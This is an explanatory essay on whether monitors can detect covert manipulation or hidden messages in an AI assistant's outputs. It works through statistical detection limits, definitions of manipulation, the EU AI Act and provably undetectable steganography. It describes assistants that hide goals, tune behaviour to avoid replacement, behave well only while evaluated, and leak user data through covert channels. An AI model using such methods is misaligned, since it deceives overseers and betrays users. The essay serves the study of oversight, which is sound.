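# Can a monitor detect covert manipulation hidden in permitted AI outputs?

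## The monitor's problem and the mathematics of telling two agents apart

An AI assistant can keep to its role in every reply and still steer users toward a goal it does not disclose. This steering is hard to catch by reading, because no single reply breaks a rule. Whether a reader can catch it at all is a question about probabilities, and statisticians, cryptographers and computer security researchers worked out much of the answer before language models existed.

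In the simplest case, a shopping assistant's customers want a kettle, and two kettles, A and B, would suit them equally well. A compliant agent, meaning one that pursues only the purposes its role allows, recommends A to half of the customers and B to the other half. A covert persuader recommends A slightly more often, say to 55% of customers, and doesn't disclose why. The role permits either recommendation, so no single reply breaks the rules, and only the proportions differ. The monitor, a person or program that examines the outputs, has to decide which of the two agents produced them.

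The baseline distribution is the set of probabilities with which a compliant agent would give each possible output in a given situation. For the kettles, it is 50% A and 50% B. We assume for now that the monitor knows this distribution exactly and knows the size of the tilt to look for. Real monitors seldom know this much, but if detection is hard with this knowledge, it is no easier without it.

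### Lampson's program and Simmons's prisoners

The worry that a program might do something else alongside its job is over fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's service program. If the service does the job badly, the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence, but if it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign of it. Cutting off the program's access to files and messages does not fully prevent this, because the owner must at least receive a copy of the bill. A service that sets the amount can encode data in it by adding or subtracting a few pence. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To close it, he proposed that the customer calculate the bill and the owner refuse the job if the figure is wrong.

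Lampson used the term covert channel only for paths that were not built to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the load of the machine. In his terms, the bill was a legitimate channel. Later writers use the term for any path, including the bill, that carries information it is not supposed to carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026) uses this wider sense in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, where he applies the story to AI agents that learn their behaviour. He also supposes that the customer can check only that the bill is roughly plausible, not that it is exactly right. The kettle monitor is in much the same position. She can see that A is a reasonable recommendation, but not that it is the one a compliant agent would have made to this customer.

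Gustavus Simmons posed a related puzzle in 1984, the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they may write to each other only if the warden reads every letter. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, and the prisoners accept the condition because they have no other way to coordinate. They succeed if a letter carries the plan but looks to the warden like any other letter.

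Steganography is hiding a message so that nobody notices it exists. In Cachin's (2000) *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, the innocent message is called the cover text. The sender uses a key, a secret shared with the receiver, to alter the cover text or compose a new one. The warden, who monitors what they send, may know everything about their method except the key.

The prisoners' side of the puzzle applies only in part to the kettle assistant, which has no accomplice or key and has to influence customers without their knowing about it, but the warden's side applies in full to the monitor. Cachin treats the warden's task as a hypothesis test, in which he must choose between two possible explanations for the letter, each with its own probabilities. The kettle monitor does the same with recommendations.

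### Why cleverness does not help past a certain point

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is accusing a compliant agent, and a miss, which is passing a covert persuader. A monitor can avoid false alarms entirely by never accusing anyone, but will then miss every persuader. A monitor who ignores the outputs and tosses a coin has a 50% rate of each error. In both cases the two rates sum to 100%, which means the monitor has learned nothing about which agent produced the outputs.

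How far below 100% the sum can go depends on how different the two agents' outputs are. Write P for the baseline distribution and Q for the persuader's. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same output. One can compute it by adding up the differences over all outputs x and halving the total:

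TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For a single kettle recommendation this is ½ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05.

The limit on the monitor now takes three lines, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives in lecture notes. Whatever method a monitor uses, it ends in an accusation for some outputs and not for others. Call the outputs that lead to an accusation R. The false alarm rate is P(R), the chance that a compliant agent produces one of them. The miss rate is 1 − Q(R), the chance that the persuader produces none. The sum is therefore 1 − [Q(R) − P(R)], and the difference in the brackets cannot exceed TV, because TV is the largest such difference there is. Hence:

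false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

A monitor attains this floor by accusing exactly when the persuader is at least as likely as the compliant agent to produce the output. If false alarms and misses are not equally bad, the best monitor still compares the two likelihoods, but with a different threshold. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics.

The floor holds for every R, so it applies however the monitor works. A keyword filter, a panel of psychologists and a superintelligent reader each amount, for this purpose, to a choice of R. A monitor that decides partly at random only averages over several such choices. Analysing the output first does not avoid the floor, since the analysis starts from the same output. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion about testing models that may be hiding an ability. No evaluator who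 sees only behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, and adding another monitor helps only if it can distinguish things that the existing ones confuse.

A monitor whose error rates are above the floor could do better if it were more intelligent. It may not know what a persuader's outputs look like, or may overlook a pattern in the wording. But in the kettle example, there is nothing to overlook. With TV at 0.05, the false alarm and miss rates after one conversation sum to at least 95%. The best rule, accusing whenever the assistant recommends A, gives 50% false alarms and 45% misses, which is barely better than flipping a coin.

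Cachin considers a warden who must never accuse an innocent party. A monitor here that tolerated no false alarms could never accuse anyone, because any record of recommendations could have come from a compliant agent. Even a compliant agent could recommend A a thousand times in a row, however unlikely that is.

### How evidence builds up over many conversations

Better detection has to come from more observations. TV is awkward for counting them, because it does not add up: two conversations do not have twice the TV of one, and a thousand cannot have more than 1. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, meet the same difficulty with a warden who listens for a radio signal under noise, and get round it with relative entropy:

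D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The logarithm in this formula is the weight of evidence in one output. A recommendation of A favours the persuader by ln(0.55/0.50), or about 0.095, and a recommendation of B favours the compliant agent by ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.105. If the agent is compliant, it recommends A and B equally often, so the weights nearly cancel, leaving an average of about 0.005 per conversation in favour of compliance. This average is the relative entropy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is the rate at which evidence accumulates, which is very slow for a 55% tilt.

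Relative entropy does add up. Over n independent conversations it is n times the figure for one. Pinsker's inequality then translates it back into TV:

TV ≤ √(D/2), and so, over n conversations, TV ≤ √(nD/2)

To have 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the monitor needs a TV of at least 0.9. If D is 0.005, the inequality implies that no monitor can achieve these error rates with fewer than about 320 conversations.

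The number that suffices is larger. Pinsker's inequality gives only a ceiling on TV, a loose one once n is large, and beyond about 400 conversations the ceiling lies above 1 and excludes nothing. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, derive a general formula for the smallest sufficient number, but only up to constant factors. For an actual figure one can use the textbook approximation in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, written with factory defects in mind:

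n ≈ [(1.645 √(0.50 × 0.50) + 1.645 √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 1,077

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%, and the number appears twice because both error rates are 5%. The monitor therefore needs about 1,080 conversations. With 1,077, she would accuse the assistant if 566 or more of its recommendations were for A. A compliant agent averages about 539 and the persuader 592, so each would land on the wrong side of that threshold about one time in twenty. If the two assistants differ only in how often they recommend A, the count contains all the evidence, and a subtler reading of the same replies would not noticeably reduce the number of conversations needed.

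Smaller tilts are much harder to detect. TTIC's *Information and Coding Theory* (2025), a problem sheet from Tulsiani's course, states that the number of tosses needed to tell a tilted coin from a fair one grows as one over the square of the tilt, so halving the tilt quadruples the number of tosses needed.

| Persuader's share for A | Lowest sum of errors after one conversation | 5% and 5% impossible below | 5% and 5% reached at about |
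|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 80 conversations | 265 conversations |
| 55% | 95% | 320 | 1,080 |
| 52.5% | 97.5% | 1,290 | 4,320 |
| 51% | 99% | 8,100 | 27,050 |

Lower error rates, by contrast, require fairly few extra conversations. Against the 55% persuader, 1% false alarms and 1% misses take about 2,150 conversations, only twice as many as before. By Stein's lemma, which Cachin quotes, if the monitor holds the false alarm rate fixed, the miss rate eventually falls by a factor of about 2.7 with every further 1/D conversations, here about 200.

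A monitor would probably need those lower error rates. Suppose that one assistant in a hundred is a covert persuader. If the monitor wrongly accuses 5% of compliant agents and misses 5% of persuaders, about five in six accusations fall on compliant agents, because there are so many more of them. With both rates at 1%, half of the accusations are still wrong. Lowering both to 0.1%, which takes about 3,800 conversations, reduces the wrong accusations to one in eleven.

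All of these figures assume that the conversations are independent, that the tilt stays the same throughout, and that the monitor has the right baseline for innocent behaviour. Cachin acknowledges that his analysis depends on the last assumption. In his model, a message can be perfectly hidden in a string of random bits if innocent letters are random bits too, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

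### The same test on language models today

Auditors already run tests of this kind on language models, mostly to catch providers that advertise one model and secretly serve another. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats such an audit as a test of whether samples from a reference model and samples from the service come from the same distribution. The number of possible replies is enormous, but language models put most of their probability on a few words at each position, so the comparison is feasible with modest samples.

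Two agents are sometimes very easy to tell apart. *SLICE* (2026) describes an audit whose prompts ask for random digits or a random integer. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and each is biased in its own reproducible way. In this audit, the most common reply from each of the two models was one the other almost never gave. TV is then close to 1, the lower bound on the errors is close to 0, and a single reply is strong evidence of which model gave it.

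A covert persuader may differ from the original model in only one way, which its designer can make as small as patience allows, whereas a model substituted to save money differs in many ways that nobody tried to remove. Research on secret collusion among AI agents finds the same trade-off. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) uses Cachin's terms and notes that agents can bring their behaviour closer to that of innocent agents only by communicating less.

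The LINEUP test in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) illustrates the monitor's position. An auditor takes a suspect reply from a service that claims to pass its users' messages on to a certain model. The auditor then sends the same conversation history to the real model several times and ranks all the replies by how much they stand out from the others. If the service is honest, the suspect reply comes from the same distribution as the rest, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The auditor can therefore set the false alarm rate at 5% without knowing what a substitute would look like. The miss rate has no such guarantee. With a 5% false alarm rate and only one recommendation to examine, the best possible monitor would miss the 55% kettle persuader 94.5% of the time.

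## Hidden messages, hidden influence and hidden purposes

"Covert manipulation" can mean at least three things, and a monitor's chance of detecting it differs for each. An agent may hide a message in its outputs for someone else to read, influence its users without their noticing, or have a hidden purpose, whether or not that purpose ever changes what it writes.

A hidden message needs a receiver. In Lampson's example, the receiver is the program's owner, who reads the customer's data from the pence in the bill. The kettle assistant could similarly send one binary digit with each recommendation, A for 0 and B for 1. If it first scrambled the digits with a random key, an accomplice who had the key could recover a customer's address from a few hundred recommendations. This need not affect the customers, because A would still come up half the time and every customer would get advice that a compliant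 agent might have given.

Hidden influence has to work on customers who have no key for decoding a message, so it must act through what they notice in ordinary reading, such as the choice of words, the facts included and which kettle comes first. The sender of a coded message does not face this constraint. An assistant that gave each customer the same replies as a compliant agent, with the same probabilities, would influence them exactly as much. To influence them more, it has to change those probabilities, and the monitor can test for that change. However, she has to compare replies to similar customers, because an assistant could keep A at 50% overall by recommending A to the customers who take advice and B to the ones who ignore it.

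A hidden purpose is a fact about the agent and is only loosely connected to its outputs. An assistant may favour A without aiming to, because the reviews in its training data happened to praise A. Another may aim to sell A but never get the opportunity. So a monitor can establish that an assistant recommends A 55% of the time without knowing why it does.

### Definitions of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". One such vulnerability is the tendency to give a vivid recent event too much weight. Manipulation can cost people money, but the authors think the deeper harm is to autonomy, people's ability to make their own decisions. An assistant that manipulates its customers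 could therefore wrong them even if the kettle it steers them to is as good as the alternative.

Some philosophers think that manipulation can also be open, as when someone makes no secret of playing on a friend's guilt. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes the view that manipulation is probably always covert. It classes influence that people know about and agree to as persuasion, and influence that they know about but don't agree to as coercion. Some cases seem to fit neither category. Someone who sees through a guilt trip, resents it and gives in anyway has not agreed to it, but still had an acceptable alternative, and coercion usually means having none. The dispute matters little here, since a covert persuader does not disclose its goal.

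Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They ask how to measure these features but do not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. An auditor can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram of the training set-up and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through people's beliefs or behaviour. If the kettle assistant's reward rose with sales of A, the path would run from its recommendation to the customer's opinion of A, then to the sale and the reward. An auditor could not see this path in the replies and would need to know how the developer trained the assistant. The auditor would also need to know what data the developer used, because a model can pick up manipulative habits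 by imitating manipulative text. An incentive is only grounds for suspicion, since a system may never learn to act on it.

Intent is harder to determine. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which they say implies nothing about whether it has a mind. They cite a more formal definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which, roughly, an agent intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better, given its beliefs about the world. A monitor sees the action and can often guess the alternatives, but the goals and beliefs are inside the agent, and a language model has no list of either that an auditor could look up.

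A monitor that can change a system's conditions, rather than only watch it, can partly get around this. If the system adapts to keep its influence over people, that suggests planning. Suppose the shop stops the assistant from recommending a kettle and lets it only describe the two. An assistant with only a habit of picking A would stop favouring it, while one that aimed to sell A might start describing A more attractively. The test isn't conclusive, because an assistant that had absorbed a high opinion of A from reviews would also write glowing descriptions, but it does provide some evidence about aims from outputs alone.

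Whether influence is covert depends mostly on what the user is aware of. A monitor can check whether a reply discloses a commercial interest, but not whether the customer understood the disclosure or guessed the interest without one. Asking customers is also unreliable, because they may be wrong about how the assistant works, and "did it push you towards A?" is a leading question. It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of for influence to count as covert. It could be how the system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or that a system is operating at all.

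Judging harm requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use a definition from Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. Unless the loss of autonomy itself counts as harm, the kettle persuader harms none of its customers by this definition, because both kettles suit them equally well. In less artificial cases, comparing users before and after a conversation is not enough, because people change anyway, and often for the better, as when a news service corrects a mistaken belief. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad, and people will disagree about that when the subject is politics.

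### The wording of the EU AI Act

Paragraph 1(a) of the EU AI Act's *Article 5* bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they do so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of individuals or groups. The distortion must work by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A 2026 amendment to Article 5 added bans on systems that generate certain sexual images and left this point unchanged.

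The phrase "the objective, or the effect" covers two things that require different kinds of evidence. An objective belongs to an agent or to the people behind it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) extend it to objectives that the system itself may implicitly pursue. An effect shows in what people do, so a regulator who can establish one does not need to prove intent. The Commission also points out, citing Carroll and colleagues, that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it. A monitor who has only the replies cannot establish an objective from them, and to establish an effect she would need to know what the users would have chosen otherwise.

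European consumer law, which the guidelines use as a model, requires less proof. A regulator must show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. Someone can judge this by reading. The test suits misleading advertisements better than covert persuaders, because an average consumer who read any one of a covert persuader's replies would find reasonable advice.

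The kettle persuader would almost certainly fall outside the prohibition. The European Commission reads "materially distorting" as requiring a substantial impact, not a minor influence, and a customer who goes home with an equally good kettle has not suffered significant harm. The same tilt in advice about loans or medicines might be prohibited. The prohibition is much narrower than the monitor's task, which is to find out whether the assistant is steering people at all.

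### Where the definitions come under strain

Suppose the assistant tells every customer that kettle A boils faster, which is true, and never mentions that kettle B is quieter, which is also true. In a starker example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. This is manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition if you don't see the speaker's aim, because it exploits the pull of vivid events. The law could also cover such cases, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A fact-checker would nevertheless pass every sentence. A monitor who knew both kettles well would notice the missing fact, but every reply omits most of what could be said about a kettle, so she would have to show that the omissions favour A more often than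 a compliant agent's would.

The order of options raises a different difficulty, because customers can see which kettle is listed first but not why. The definitions leave open what customers must be unaware of for influence to be covert, so it is unclear whether this counts. Such arrangements can matter. Carroll and colleagues note that the default on an organ donor form has a large effect on how many people register, because changing it takes effort. Yet order is probably the easiest of these cases for a monitor. A compliant agent has no reason to put either kettle first, so she can count how often each comes first and compare the result with the even split expected by chance. The shop could also shuffle the list itself, which would remove the agent's opportunity, much as Lampson's customer removed one by calculating the bill.

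Warmth of tone is harder to measure. An assistant might be slightly friendlier whenever a customer leans towards A. No rule forbids friendly replies, and the customer may enjoy them, but giving them selectively uses people's wish for approval to influence their choice. The monitor might not detect this from the assistant's average warmth, since the assistant could be cooler to customers who lean towards B. She would have to score the warmth of each reply and compare the two groups. She would then have to rule out innocent explanations, such as customers who like A writing more cheerfully and the assistant matching their tone.

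Now suppose the assistant gives a sound argument for an undisclosed reason. It correctly explains that A uses less electricity for someone who boils one cup at a time, but it chooses this argument because its developer earns a commission on A. The customer can check the argument, and the hidden motive does not make it less sound. The argument exploits no weakness, so it is not manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense, and if anything it has improved the customer's ability to make an informed decision. Reading this one reply cannot reveal the motive, but reading many such replies might. If there are equally sound arguments for B and the assistant seldom uses them, its advice as a whole is slanted even though each argument is good.

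When an assistant discloses its sponsor, the motive is in plain view, and a monitor can confirm this from a single reply. *Recital 29* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they are lawful. But a sponsored assistant that recommends A to 55% of customers produces the same count as the covert persuader, so a monitor that only counted recommendations would flag both. Disclosure also doesn't excuse every technique, because the Commission reads the Act's prohibition as also covering techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist.

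### Two agents with the same outputs

Imagine two kettle assistants that give exactly the same replies, with the same probabilities, in every situation. The first chooses between kettles A and B by tossing a coin. The second aims to sell as many of kettle A as it can. Before each reply, it works out how far it could favour A, concludes that favouring A at all would eventually get it replaced, and so tosses a coin too.

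A monitor that reads only outputs cannot tell the two assistants apart. The total variation distance between their output distributions is 0, so the monitor's false alarm and miss rates always sum to at least 100%. More conversations do not help, because each one adds a relative entropy of 0. Trick questions and staged tests do not help either, because the assistants respond alike to those too.

The thought experiment assumes that a goal can also consist in the reasoning behind behaviour, as in Carroll and colleagues' account of intent. This assumption is at least coherent, because two programs can reach the same outputs by different calculations. Someone who thinks that a goal is just a pattern of behaviour would say that the second assistant has no hidden goal if nothing would ever make it act differently.

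There is a good case that the second assistant does not manipulate its customers, just as a cashier who gives correct change only because there is a camera above the till does not cheat anyone. Each customer is as likely to get any given piece of advice from the second assistant as from the first, and so is as likely to believe it, act on it or regret it. If the second assistant exploits some weakness in customers, so does the first.

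One argument that the second assistant does manipulate customers is that it conceals its motive. Customers take its advice believing that it is there to help them choose, and many would trust it less if they knew its real aim. Its good conduct also depends on monitoring, since it might start to favour A if the shop stopped monitoring, whereas the first assistant would not.

That last point is the most worrying, but it drops the premise that the two assistants behave identically in every situation. If they would act differently once the monitoring stopped, they have behaved identically only in the situations that have come up so far. If the premise holds strictly, the first answer seems right, because manipulation is something an agent does to people, and the second assistant does nothing to its customers that the first does not. It steers nobody, so it isn't a covert persuader, but it has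 a purpose that its role does not allow, which makes it noncompliant and is still a reason to distrust it. Evidence of that purpose would have to come from the assistant's training or its internal workings.

The weaker premise, identical behaviour so far, is the realistic one. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems performed perfectly in the situations they were trained on and then pursued different goals in unfamiliar ones. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then resumes its bad behaviour. In such cases there is a difference to find, but the monitor's existing records don't contain it and can even make it harder to detect. Suppose the second assistant serves 10,000 customers fairly and then begins to recommend A 55% of the time. Testing the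 next 1,080 conversations separately would be enough to catch the change, with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. If she pooled them with the earlier ones, A's share would be only about 50.5%, which a compliant agent would reach by chance roughly 15% of the time.

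## When a hidden message cannot be detected

The second of those two assistants escapes the monitor by never acting on its aim. An agent that sends hidden messages can act on its aim and still escape. It can repeatedly leak customers' data while giving the same replies as a compliant agent, with the same probabilities, as long as the recipient knows how to read them. Cryptographers have proved that this is possible under certain assumptions, some of which chatbots meet better than people writing letters do.

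### Cachin's definition

Cachin published his definition of a secure scheme in 1998 and a revised version in 2004. Let P be the distribution of innocent texts and Q the distribution of texts that carry a hidden message. A scheme is ε-secure if the relative entropy D(P‖Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Relative entropy here is in bits (base-2 logarithms), and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The kettle persuader's tilt is about 0.007 bits per conversation.

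The definition limits what a monitor can do. Take one who never accuses an innocent writer, and let A be the set of texts that she passes. An innocent writer produces only texts in A, so P(A) = 1, and her miss rate is Q(A). By sorting texts into two piles, passed and accused, she discards some of the information in them, and discarding information never increases relative entropy. The relative entropy between the piles is log₂(1/Q(A)), because innocent texts never land in the accused pile. This cannot exceed ε, and so:

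miss rate ≥ 2^(−ε)

A monitor that raises no false alarms misses at least 99.3% of hidden messages at ε = 0.01, and at least half at ε = 1. Its miss rate can be this low only if the sender sometimes writes something no innocent writer would and otherwise writes exactly like one. If the monitor accepts some false alarms, Pinsker's inequality limits its accuracy instead. At ε = 0.01, the total variation distance between innocent and message-carrying outputs is at most 0.059, so the monitor's false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least 94%.

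Relative entropy adds up across independent letters, so ε has to cover everything the monitor sees. If each letter adds 0.01 bits, the monitor's lowest possible miss rate falls to 50% after a hundred letters and to 0.1% after a thousand. A sender who keeps writing is therefore protected only if each letter adds exactly zero.

### A toy case with two wordings

A monitor can sometimes do no better than chance at detecting a hidden message. Suppose the assistant has chosen kettle A on its merits and can say so in two ways, "I'd go for A" or "A is my pick". A compliant agent picks one of the two at random, with equal probability. A covert sender wants to tell an accomplice one bit about the customer, 1 if she lives alone and 0 if she doesn't. The sender and accomplice tossed a fair coin beforehand to decide which wording stands for which bit, and they kept the result secret.

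| Secret coin | To send 0 | To send 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | "I'd go for A" | "A is my pick" |
| Tails | "A is my pick" | "I'd go for A" |

The coin makes each wording equally likely whichever bit the sender wants to send, so the text has exactly the same distribution as it would without a hidden message. P and Q are therefore the same, and no test can do better than chance at detecting the message. The accomplice can still read the bit with certainty because they know how the coin fell.

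Knowing the table, or even knowing that this customer lives alone, would not help the monitor. Both wordings appear in the right-hand column, each with probability one half, just as for a compliant agent.

The scheme depends entirely on the coin. Without it, "A is my pick" would always mean "lives alone", and if 30% of customers lived alone, that wording would appear 30% of the time instead of 50%. The pair also needs a new toss for each message. If they reused one toss, ten customers in a row who live alone would all get the same wording, which a compliant agent would produce by chance only once in 512 times.

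Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that, to avoid detection, a covert sender must match an honest sender's distribution over the whole transcript, not just for each message. In their example, each of two messages is a fair coin toss when taken alone, but the covert sender always makes them equal. An honest sender's messages would be equal only half the time, so a monitor who sees both can tell the difference.

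A sender who follows this rule needs a fresh secret toss for every bit, so the key must be as long as all the messages the pair will ever send. The one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without the key, needs a key that long for the same reason.

### Wordings that are not equally likely

Real phrases are seldom equally common. If a compliant agent says "I'd go for A" 60% of the time, the toy scheme would lower that to 50%. This shift is twice as large as the kettle persuader's, and a monitor could catch it by counting wordings.

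Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, describe all the schemes that avoid this. The sender first scrambles the message with the key, so that each scrambled bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities for the scrambled message and the text, in which the totals for each are fixed in advance. For the two wordings, one such table is:

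| | "I'd go for A" | "A is my pick" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled bit is 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Scrambled bit is 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The sender always uses the first wording when the bit is 0, and uses the second wording four times out of five when it is 1. The bottom row matches the compliant agent exactly, so the monitor again cannot detect the message. But the message is less clear, because "A is my pick" always means 1, while "I'd go for A" means 0 only five times out of six. The accomplice therefore needs some repetition to be sure of the message.

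Their first theorem is that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. This is true because any scheme, together with the probabilities of the scrambled messages, fills in a table like this one. The column totals are the probabilities of the texts that the monitor sees, and the scheme is perfectly secure exactly when these totals equal the innocent probabilities.

The second theorem identifies the best of these tables. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution, in bits, and the information that a text carries about the scrambled message is

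entropy of the scrambled message + entropy of the text − entropy of the table

The first two terms are fixed, so a scheme carries the most information when its table has the lowest possible entropy. Such a table is called a minimum entropy coupling. In the example, this scheme carries 1 + 0.97 − 1.36, or about 0.61 bits per reply.

Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but fast methods come within one bit of it. They still keep the totals exact, so the sender can hide somewhat less information, but the message is no easier to detect. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues applied their method to text from GPT-2, an early language model, they measured a divergence about the size of the computer's rounding errors.

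All this assumes Cachin's model, where the sender, receiver and monitor know the exact distribution of innocent text. That assumption helps the monitor, but it is also demanding for the receiver. For text from a language model, the receiver would need the same model and the same conversation up to that point.

### Differences that no feasible test can find

A key as long as the message is cumbersome. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) gives a scheme whose key grows in proportion to the message, then shortens the key with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a long one that looks random.

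Security is then no longer perfect. Suppose the pair stretch a 128-bit key to hide a long message in English. A monitor with unlimited time could in principle tell the assistant's replies from innocent ones by trying every possible key and checking whether any turned the replies into English, which would almost never happen with innocent replies. But at a trillion keys a second, the search would take about ten billion billion years.

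Hopper, Langford and von Ahn made this weaker kind of security precise in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). They defined it as a game, which the longer 2009 journal version sets out in full. The warden is given a sealed box that either hides messages with a random key or produces innocent texts of the same length, and he has to work out which. He knows the hiding method and the probabilities of innocent texts, but not the key. He can query the box many times and choose which messages it should hide.

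The warden's advantage is the difference between how often he answers "hiding" when the box is hiding messages and how often he does so when it isn't. This equals 1 minus the sum of his false alarm and miss rates (or that sum minus 1, if he does worse than chance), so the game measures the same thing as the earlier limit on monitors, but counts only feasible tests. A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. A scheme is secure if every warden limited to feasible tests has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length.

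The proof that such schemes exist first supposes that sender and receiver share an endless table of truly random coin tosses. Their texts would then have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, as in the toy case. In practice, they share a short key to a pseudorandom function, which imitates such a table. If a warden could tell their texts from innocent ones, anyone could use him to tell the function from a truly random table, and so break it, exactly as reliably as he detects hidden messages.

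The sender does not need the long key if one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples of innocent text. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, and their existence is enough to build pseudorandom functions. Under these conditions, reading more perceptively does not help a monitor detect the message unless it can also break the cryptography.

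### Doing without a shared secret

The prisoners in Simmons's puzzle could have agreed on a key before their arrest. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) covers the case of two people who have never met or exchanged a secret. The receiver can publish one key and keep a matching private one. A monitor with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the published one and read whatever the receiver reads, so the two people cannot hide messages from it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a real monitor cannot work out the private key in feasible time. The paper gives the first protocols for hiding messages with a public key, and for agreeing on a secret key through messages that themselves look innocent.

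Vaikuntanathan and Zamir revisited covert key exchange in 2026, when the parties could be AI agents. Schroeder de Witt cites their work and the earlier theorems to support the claim that capable agents can build channels that a passive monitor with realistic computing power could not detect in practice. The agents need no shared secret key if their messages contain enough randomness, but they do need something else in common that lets them coordinate. He describes the assumptions about this as strong.

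### Hiding a message in a chatbot's reply

Two results apply directly to language models. The first is a watermark designed by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise text from its own model. Most earlier watermarks left traces because they slightly changed the model's choice of words. According to *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024), this one leaves the probabilities unchanged and ties the model's random choices to a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even after sending both as many prompts as time allows.

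Zamir extended the method to hide a message of the sender's choice instead of just a mark. In his example, Llama 2, Meta's language model, wrote a student's anonymous email asking a professor for an easier exam. The email looks ordinary, but it hides ten bits that encode the initials of the person who requested it.

Unlike with minimum entropy coupling, the receiver needs only the key and the text, not the prompt or the model's probabilities, but the scheme's security is computational rather than perfect. The scheme also guarantees that the hidden message does no noticeable harm to the quality of the text, since any loss of quality that someone could feasibly measure would be a way to detect the message. A monitor therefore cannot rely on users complaining that the assistant sounds odd.

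### Which assumptions a deployed chatbot meets

The theorems require a sender who can sample innocent text. Hopper and colleagues show that this requirement is unavoidable, because if nobody can feasibly tell a sender's texts from innocent ones, the sender's method is itself a way to produce innocent-looking text. They also warn that their security proofs hold only if the sampling is perfect, which means that draws are independent and the sender can return to the same point and draw again. A person who writes a letter twice will remember the first attempt, so the two drafts are not independent, and a real warden could exploit that.

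A chatbot comes much closer to this ideal. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software around it can restart it from the same point as often as needed. If the compliant agent is this same model without the hidden message, the sender has access to the innocent distribution, up to rounding errors. The match would be much less certain if the monitor expected replies from a human adviser or from another model that the sender could not run.

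The sender in this argument is the whole deployed system, including the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities. A developer, or an intruder who controlled that software, would easily meet the assumption. The model itself does not control how the software picks words. Whether current models can hide messages just through what they choose to write is an empirical question.

The text must also be partly random. Hopper and colleagues require that a sender regularly has a plausible alternative to what he writes. Zamir notes that nobody can hide a message undetectably in the output of a deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt. His scheme also needs each reply to have a minimum amount of randomness, which grows with the length of the key. Less random replies recur so often that a monitor would notice a change in them. Ordinary prose usually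 has enough randomness, since the amount grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A chatbot that writes several paragraphs about kettles would therefore meet this condition, but one that only answers "1.7 litres" would not.

An operator could make this assumption false by having the chatbot always choose the most likely word. A monitor with a copy of the model and the conversation could then recompute each reply and flag any difference. The replies would be less varied, though, and small differences between computers might cause some false alarms.

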